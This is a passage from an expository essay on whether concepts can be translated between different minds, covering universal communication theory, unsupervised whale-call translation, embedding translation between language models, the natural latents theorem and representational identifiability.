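The user then picks ways of communicating at random according to its own guesses, instead of trying every possible program. The user's running time is polynomial in the server's usual time divided by the agreement, which here is 10 per cent. Even a small agreement can therefore make communication practical.

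This does not help with a random password, which the user has almost no chance of guessing. But it can help with passwords that are not meant to keep anyone out. For example, a PostScript printer expects files to begin with "%!PS-Adobe", which a programmer who knows about printers would try early. A user who cannot decide between two theories about what servers expect can split its attempts evenly between them, which slows it down only by a constant factor.

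The 2010 result requires a different kind of common ground. The user and the server still need no common language, but they need similar expectations about how someone might try to communicate. Drake relied on such an expectation when he listened at hydrogen's frequency. Juba and Sudan found no agreed account of which ways of communicating are natural, even among people, so nobody can say how much our expectations would overlap with an extraterrestrial's. They probably overlap much more with those of an AI system trained on human writing.

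### Translating whales without talking to them

Scientists who study whales have recordings of their calls, but no dictionary and no way to hold a conversation. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked whether recordings alone could be enough to translate the calls. Their standard is stricter than Juba and Sudan's because the translation must match the one a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give, even if another would be just as useful. Where English has no suitable words, she might translate a call as "something about echolocation".

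The method chooses the translator whose output is most plausible in English, according to a language model. For example, GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than a thousand times more likely than the same sentence with "father". A wrong translator may occasionally produce a plausible sentence, but it is less likely to do so consistently over many sentences. If it translated every "reef" as "ocean basin", it would soon produce implausible sentences about sea turtles living in the deep ocean.

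The first of two mathematical models treats a language as a network of facts, such as which animals eat which. Suppose you know these English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals). You then find three sentences in Welsh:

- bwytaodd siarc siarc
- bwytaodd eog bennog
- bwytaodd siarc eog

Since "bwytaodd" is in every sentence, it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind in the English list, so "siarc" must be "shark". That makes "eog" salmon and "bennog" herring, which is roughly right, although "bwytaodd" actually means "ate".

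Without the first Welsh sentence, you would know only that a siarc eats an eog and an eog eats a bennog. The three words could mean shark, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysid. The first sentence adds a fact about sharks that removes the ambiguity, which is why a more complex language can be easier to translate.

For randomly generated networks, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that with at least 99 per cent probability the translator's error rate is at most a constant times

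log *n* / (α² *d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

Here *n* is the number of things in the English network, *r* the number in the other language's network, *d* the average number of links per thing, and *m* the number of recorded sentences. The common ground, α, is 1 if the two networks agree about every fact and close to 0 if they agree barely more often than they would by chance.

More recordings reduce only the second term. The first term remains even with unlimited recordings, because some things may have such similar links that nobody can tell them apart. If the common ground falls by half, the language needs four times as many links per thing to keep the first term the same.

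The second model assumes that the laws of nature rule out some of the same messages in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", but it does not require the language to have any structure. A translator that often produces such nonsense is probably wrong. The error grows with the length of the translator. It falls as the share of messages that are nonsense in both languages rises, and as the recordings increase, though the benefit of more recordings is limited by how many different messages the language contains.

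The results are encouraging, but Goldwasser and colleagues tested them only on artificial languages. In one experiment, each network had at most ten items. The theory also assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates, and it does not account for how long a computer would need to find it. A good translation program for human languages can have five billion weights, far too many for a search that tries every program in turn.

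### Translating between language models

Many AI language systems turn a passage of text into an embedding, a representation of the whole passage. One system cannot use another's embeddings directly, but researchers have translated embeddings from one system to another without paired examples.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network called vec2vec to translate between them. They gave it embeddings of a million passages from one program and a million different passages from another, so it never saw the same passage in both forms. It learned to meet three conditions:

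- A second network, trained to spot the difference, should not be able to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding to the other program's form and back should return the original.
- The similarities between passages should stay the same after translation.

Jha and colleagues then translated the first program's embeddings of new passages and looked for the closest embedding to each from the second program. The main test had 8,192 passages to choose from, so random guessing would find the right one about 0.01 per cent of the time. The table leaves out pairs of programs with the same underlying design, because their embeddings were already similar enough to match without translation.

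| Test | How often the closest embedding was the right one |
|---|---|
| New passages from the training source | 82–100% |
| Tweets, with 800 to choose from | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Translation to or from CLIP, which also learned from images | 0–72% |

On the main test, the similarity between translated and real embeddings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across all pairs, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The translations also kept some of the meaning. For the best pair, another program given only the translated embeddings of 50 company emails could recover information about 80 per cent of the emails. But training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. For one pair, accuracy fell from 92 per cent with a million embeddings from the first program to 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

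*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) presents a simpler method that may work just as well. It groups each program's embeddings into clusters, then matches the two sets of clusters by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own set. It uses these matches to calculate a rotation that aligns the two sets of embeddings, then refines the rotation step by step. Dar reports that the method equals or beats vec2vec while using 60,000 samples instead of two million.

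If a near-rotation is enough, the overall arrangement of meanings must be much the same in these programs. This is compatible with Gröger's finding that exact distances differ between networks, since Gröger compared vision models with language models, and vec2vec also did worse with CLIP. The programs that matched best had all learned from human text, and both methods assume that the two sets of passages come from the same kind of source. In Goldwasser's terms, the programs had much common ground. Jha and colleagues could also score their translations against the right answers, which nobody has for whales.

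### Waiting for replies and checking goals

Juba and Sudan's user needs replies, which is a serious problem between stars. An exchange with the nearest other star system would take more than eight years. Trying a million passwords one by one would take over eight million years, but a sender could transmit them all at once and wait for a single reply. An interactive proof is harder to shorten this way, because the server must not know the user's random number before it sends its formula. Fifty rounds would take more than 400 years.

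A reader can test guesses about a fixed message even without replies, as the Chaffins did. Juba and Sudan also suggest that a sender could show intelligence by transmitting a hard puzzle and then its solution, such as the product of two enormous primes followed by the primes themselves. A reader who could not have factored the product can still check the solution by multiplying the primes.

The user also cannot know in advance whether a server is helpful. After a million failed attempts, the server may be unhelpful, or the user may not have reached the right translator yet. Success does not show that the server has a mind, either, since a calculator with unlabelled keys would count as a helpful server for someone who wanted to multiply.

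Requiring goals to be checkable excludes more of ordinary conversation. An extraterrestrial might want to explain why it sent a message, describe its planet's history or apologise for something. People could check little of this by calculation. Nor could they check whether another civilisation meant to attack, which matters most for the danger Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis describe.

Juba and Sudan suggest that every reasonable goal of communication has a checkable version, so the lack of a common language is no barrier. This works well in cases such as teaching, where a teacher who cannot look inside a student's head can set new problems and see how the student does. It is less convincing for promises. People could check a promise to send a signal on a certain date by waiting until then, but they could never finish checking a promise not to attack.

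Goldwasser and colleagues raise the puzzle of two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. They communicate successfully by Juba and Sudan's standard if each achieves what it wanted, but not by the mermaid's, because she would have translated their words differently. The first standard is enough for someone who wants a page printed, but someone who wants to know whether a whale is grieving needs the second. Neither recordings nor fluent translations can show for certain that a translator has met that second standard.

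## When one mind's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's

A proof can guarantee that some concepts translate between minds, which fluent conversation cannot do. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when anyone could work out a concept in one mind from the concepts of any other mind that makes the same predictions. They found conditions that guarantee this and showed that no weaker conditions would be enough.

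### Two explanations of the same observations

People often explain what they observe by something they cannot observe directly, as when a doctor explains a rash and fever by an infection. Statisticians call the hidden quantity a latent variable, or latent. Two minds can make the same predictions using different latents, which is the problem Quine raised about translation.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who assign probabilities to everything they might observe. They make three assumptions:

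- Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about certain observations.
- They agree on how to divide those observations into two or more parts.
- Each has a latent that fully explains the connection between the parts.

A latent that meets the last condition is a mediator. Once you know its value, you can learn nothing more about the other parts by studying one of them. For example, temperature mediates between the left and right sides of a closed container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. If the left side is hot, you can expect the right side to be hot too. But if you already know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the atoms on the right by studying those on the left.

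Temperature is also redundant, meaning each part alone is enough to determine it. A thermometer on either side of the container gives the same reading. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that is both a mediator and redundant a natural latent.

According to their theorem, Alice can be sure that any latent Bob uses determines hers, if and only if hers is natural. Bob may never have thought about temperature, but whatever he uses to explain the gas must contain enough information to work out its temperature.

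### Why the translation has to exist

A simpler example shows why the theorem is true. A factory packs gloves in pairs, either both red or both green. Each glove may also have small flaws, independent of the flaws in the other. Colour is a natural latent because you can learn it from either glove, and once you know it, examining one glove gives you no more information about the other.

Suppose Bob explains the matching gloves by some other latent, and one of its values leaves red and green equally likely. Because his latent is a mediator, the colours of the two gloves must be independent given that value, like two tosses of a coin. A quarter of these boxes would then have a red left glove and a green right one. But Alice and Bob agree that this never happens, so Bob's latent must determine the colour. By the same argument, a mediator must determine any quantity that each part reveals on its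 own.

The glove example also illustrates the proof that only natural latents are safe. Suppose the factory has four machines, identical except that two make only red pairs and two make only green pairs. Alice could use the machine's number as her latent, since it explains why the gloves match. But the number is not redundant, because a red glove could have come from either of two machines.

Bob is allowed to use the left glove as his latent. This meets the condition because someone who already knows everything about the left glove learns nothing about the right one by looking at the left one again. But Bob could not work out Alice's machine number from the left glove. He could also have chosen the right glove, so Alice needs a latent that he can work out from either one. Redundancy means that each glove determines the latent by itself.

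A reader of the online version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the theorem must assume Alice's latent is a mediator. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which anyone can translate because it contains no information.

The translation may work in only one direction. If Alice's latent is the colour and Bob's is the machine number, Bob can work out Alice's latent but Alice cannot work out his. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

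### A coin tossed two thousand times

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is certain has none. If mediation fails by ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits for each part, someone who knows the mediator has at most

ε_med + 2 × ε_red

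bits of uncertainty about the redundant quantity.

In one example, Carol has a biased coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most of the tosses were heads or tails, and then does the same with another 1,000. The two batches are independent once you know the bias, so ε_med is zero. They nearly always have the same majority, so you can usually work out the first majority from the second batch. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain.

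A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand tosses reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch. This limit can be halved because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, though Wentworth and Lorell leave the proof to the reader. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

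The majority is redundant, but it is not a natural latent. If the first batch contains 900 heads, you should expect about 900 in the second, and knowing only that most tosses were heads would not explain this. The coin's bias does explain it, and each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. This requires two large batches because a single toss reveals very little about the bias, just as the speed of a single atom reveals little about the temperature of a gas.

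### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only when the parts have some quantity exactly in common and are otherwise independent, as the gloves are. Many related things don't meet this condition. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days, and their reports agree on three days out of four. All four combinations of reports occur, so knowing one report never makes the other certain.

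Alice might think that the first station is always right and the second is wrong on a quarter of days. Bob might think the reverse. They make identical predictions about the reports, and each view fully explains why the reports tend to agree. But on one day in four they disagree about whether it rained, and no further reports from these stations could show who is right.

Other cases are harder to classify. A comment on the 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Temperature explains why the two are connected, but you can't work out the exact temperature from either. Once you have seen the mirror, though, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell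 call a variable like this a stochastic natural latent.

Such a latent does not meet the theorem's strict condition of redundancy, but a coarser latent might. For example, if the mirror and your skin change at about the same temperature, both reveal whether the room is above or below it. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does one that approximately meets the strict condition. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in the proof. In August 2026, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* presented a replacement proof. The earlier proof's failure is a reason for some caution about the new one, but the translation theorem does not depend on either.

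### What Alice and Bob already share

Someone who thinks that a mind generalises only within its own senses and concepts can accept the theorem but deny its assumptions. The first assumption, equal predictions, is a strong one for minds with different inductive biases, as the example of the lamp with three switches showed. More evidence may bring two minds' predictions closer, but only about things that both can observe. A person and a tick can observe few of the same things, whereas a person and Nagel's sightless Martian could make the same predictions about a thermometer they can both read.

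Alice and Bob do not have to agree about everything, but nearly equal predictions are not always enough to guarantee translation, according to the discussion of *Natural Latents*. The discussion also mentions a version of the result, based on program length, that does tolerate small differences. One reader explained that this tolerance matters for advanced AI because, if a superintelligent system predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its concepts for that part would still largely determine ours.

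The assumption that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same parts can also be challenged. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik, Leon and Lawrence describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If Alice treats each particle's position as a part, either part reveals the side. Bob might instead describe the system by its centre of mass and the gap between the particles. The gap need not reveal the side, so Bob may have no connection between his parts to explain.

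Wentworth answers that physical influences are local, so the universe strongly favours dividing things by place and time. This did not convince the critics, because physicists often find it useful to describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and the particles' distances from it. Wentworth's answer works well for creatures that deal with separate objects, but less well for Atiyah's jellyfish.

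The third assumption, that each latent fully explains the connection, excludes minds that have noticed a pattern but cannot explain it, and Bennett's organisms whose vocabulary has nothing for what connects the parts. The theorem therefore does not refute the pessimistic view, but anyone who grants all three assumptions has to accept that natural latents translate. The assumptions are easier to grant for a person and an AI system that learned from human writing than for a person and a tick. Even so, one of the theorem's creators told a reader that anyone trying to apply it directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused".

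A guaranteed translation may also be impossible in practice. Erik and colleagues object that the theory covers what information a mind holds but not how the mind encodes it. If Alice's latent is a pair of enormous primes and Bob's is their product, each determines the other, but the product may be too hard to factor. Wentworth accepted this criticism. He and Lorell also say that two agents would have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem would not settle what "gavagai" means, because Quine's rival translations carry the same information.

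### Equal predictions and similar representations

Research on identifiability in machine learning gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of systems. It asks how much a model's predictions reveal about its representations. Many language models calculate the probability of the next word from two lists of numbers, f(x) for the text so far and g(y) for a possible next word. They multiply the matching numbers and add up the results to get a score, f(x) · g(y), and give higher probabilities to words with higher scores. For any two words y and z,

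log p(y | x) − log p(z | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(z)).

The probabilities therefore fix a weighted sum of the numbers in f(x) for every pair of words. With enough varied words, these sums tightly constrain f(x). *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that if two such models always give the same probabilities, each model's representations are a linear transformation of the other's. This means that taking weighted sums can convert one into the other, for example by rotating or stretching the whole arrangement.

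The words and texts must be varied enough to use every dimension of the representation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, expect this to hold easily in a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 word pieces and at most a few thousand numbers in each representation. The result applies to the representation from which the model directly calculates its probabilities, not to every layer. Unlike Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, it guarantees a translation that is easy to compute.

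Nielsen and colleagues also proved that almost equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations. Their proof rearranges the answers inside a model, as in this example with four kinds of picture:

| Position | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| North | Cat | Cat |
| East | Dog | Lorry |
| South | Lorry | Dog |
| West | Car | Car |

Each model places a picture in the direction of the right answer. If both are extremely confident, they give the right answer nearly all the probability, so their predictions are almost identical and differ only in how they divide the tiny remainder among the wrong answers. But cats are opposite lorries in model A and opposite dogs in model B. A linear transformation keeps opposite points opposite, so none can turn one arrangement into the other.

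Nielsen and colleagues also saw this in practice when they trained networks to recognise small photographs from ten classes. Some of the networks performed about equally well but had quite different representations. The researchers then defined another measure of how close two models' predictions are, which uses the logarithms of the probabilities, so the difference between one chance in ten thousand and one in a million can matter. Close predictions on this measure do imply similar representations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks had closer predictions on this measure and more similar representations.

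The way networks learn may also make them more alike than their predictions require. Ziyin and Chuang studied simplified networks whose layers only take weighted sums. Most of the best possible solutions do not share representations, but the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, finds ones that do. Two networks of different sizes, trained on different data, then have the same representations in every pair of layers, apart from a rotation. Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways this can fail. If real networks converge for the same reason, their agreement is weak evidence about minds that learn by some other method.

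Two networks can also agree without either having found the quantities that produced the data. With the photographs of wolves in snow, for example, both could be relying on the snow rather than the animal. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) addresses the harder question of whether a network has found those quantities, and suggests that an answer could help explain the Platonic representation hypothesis.

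### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth had proposed some years earlier. According to this hypothesis, most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and many kinds of mind arrive at approximately the same concepts. Erik and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon obscures such small effects. Any other animal running from the cat would need the same summary.

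Under the hypothesis, natural abstractions are also fairly distinct from one another. A rotating gear has a speed and a temperature, and someone could invent a quantity that combines half of one with a third of the other. The hypothesis predicts that minds will use speed and temperature rather than such mixtures. It allows for minds that don't yet have every concept. A person who has never seen snow, for instance, can learn the concept from a few examples.

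Besides the problems with encoding and the choice of parts, Erik and colleagues in 2023 had several other criticisms of the mathematics behind the hypothesis. An early result concerned what information survives over infinite distances, but information can matter without travelling that far. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Also, no theorem implied that different minds would learn the same abstractions, or that these abstractions would be distinct. Erik and colleagues therefore recommended relying mainly on experiments and examples.

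The 2025 theorem avoids the objection about infinite distances because it applies to two finite parts and gives explicit limits on the error. It shows that natural latents translate if its assumptions hold, but not that minds will use them. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the parts, so it suits a mind that can store or transmit only a little. It also contains everything that each part reveals by itself, so a mind can still recover it when one observation is missing.

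The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Erik and colleagues cite signs that good networks converge, but they also cite a study by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *Condensation* introduces, also tries to explain why minds share concepts. It concerns how to organise information so that a mind can retrieve only what it needs, much as a library catalogue does. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that this theory also assumes agreement about some observations, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and tries to derive agreement about abstract concepts from that. Because it assumes some agreement at the start, it does not avoid the pessimist's main objection either.

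*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts more weight on how concepts change. It accepts that people on different continents form similar concepts, but points out that scientific concepts often split, merge or shift their boundaries as explanations improve. Wentworth and Lorell think natural latents could also help with understanding these changes. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory makes the same predictions and explains how the two parts are connected, the new theory's latents must determine any natural latent of the old one. This would limit how incommensurable human and alien physics could be, although it would not guarantee that any particular concept, such as Newton's "mass", was natural.

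### Whether the guarantee covers mathematics

The theorem is about quantities that could have had other values, such as the temperature of a gas, whereas the product of 23 and 73 can only be 1679. An ideal reasoner assigns probability 1 to this fact, so the product behaves like the constant that Alice could translate without communicating anything. The theorem assumes ideal reasoners, so it leaves out the uncertainty that real mathematicians have about many mathematical statements.

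Erik and colleagues also say that work on natural abstractions does not directly cover mathematical ones. They suggest that a mathematical idea could become a natural abstraction if it appears often enough in the physical world. Their example is the Fibonacci sequence, which appears often in nature. Each number in the sequence is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on).

The number of things in a group can be a natural latent. Suppose Alice and Bob have two photographs of a flock, taken from different angles with every sheep in view. If the photographs have nothing else in common, the number of sheep is a natural latent, and Bob's explanation of why the photographs match must determine that number.

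But Bob does not need a concept of number. He might be a shepherd who recognises every sheep and explains the match by listing which ones are in the flock. Alice could work out from his list that there are 23 sheep, even if he has never counted past three. She could also work out that 23 is prime by her definition, or that it is not prime by the definition used on Twin-Prime Earth. The theorem guarantees that Bob's concepts contain the information Alice needs for her count, but not that Bob can count or would understand her answer.
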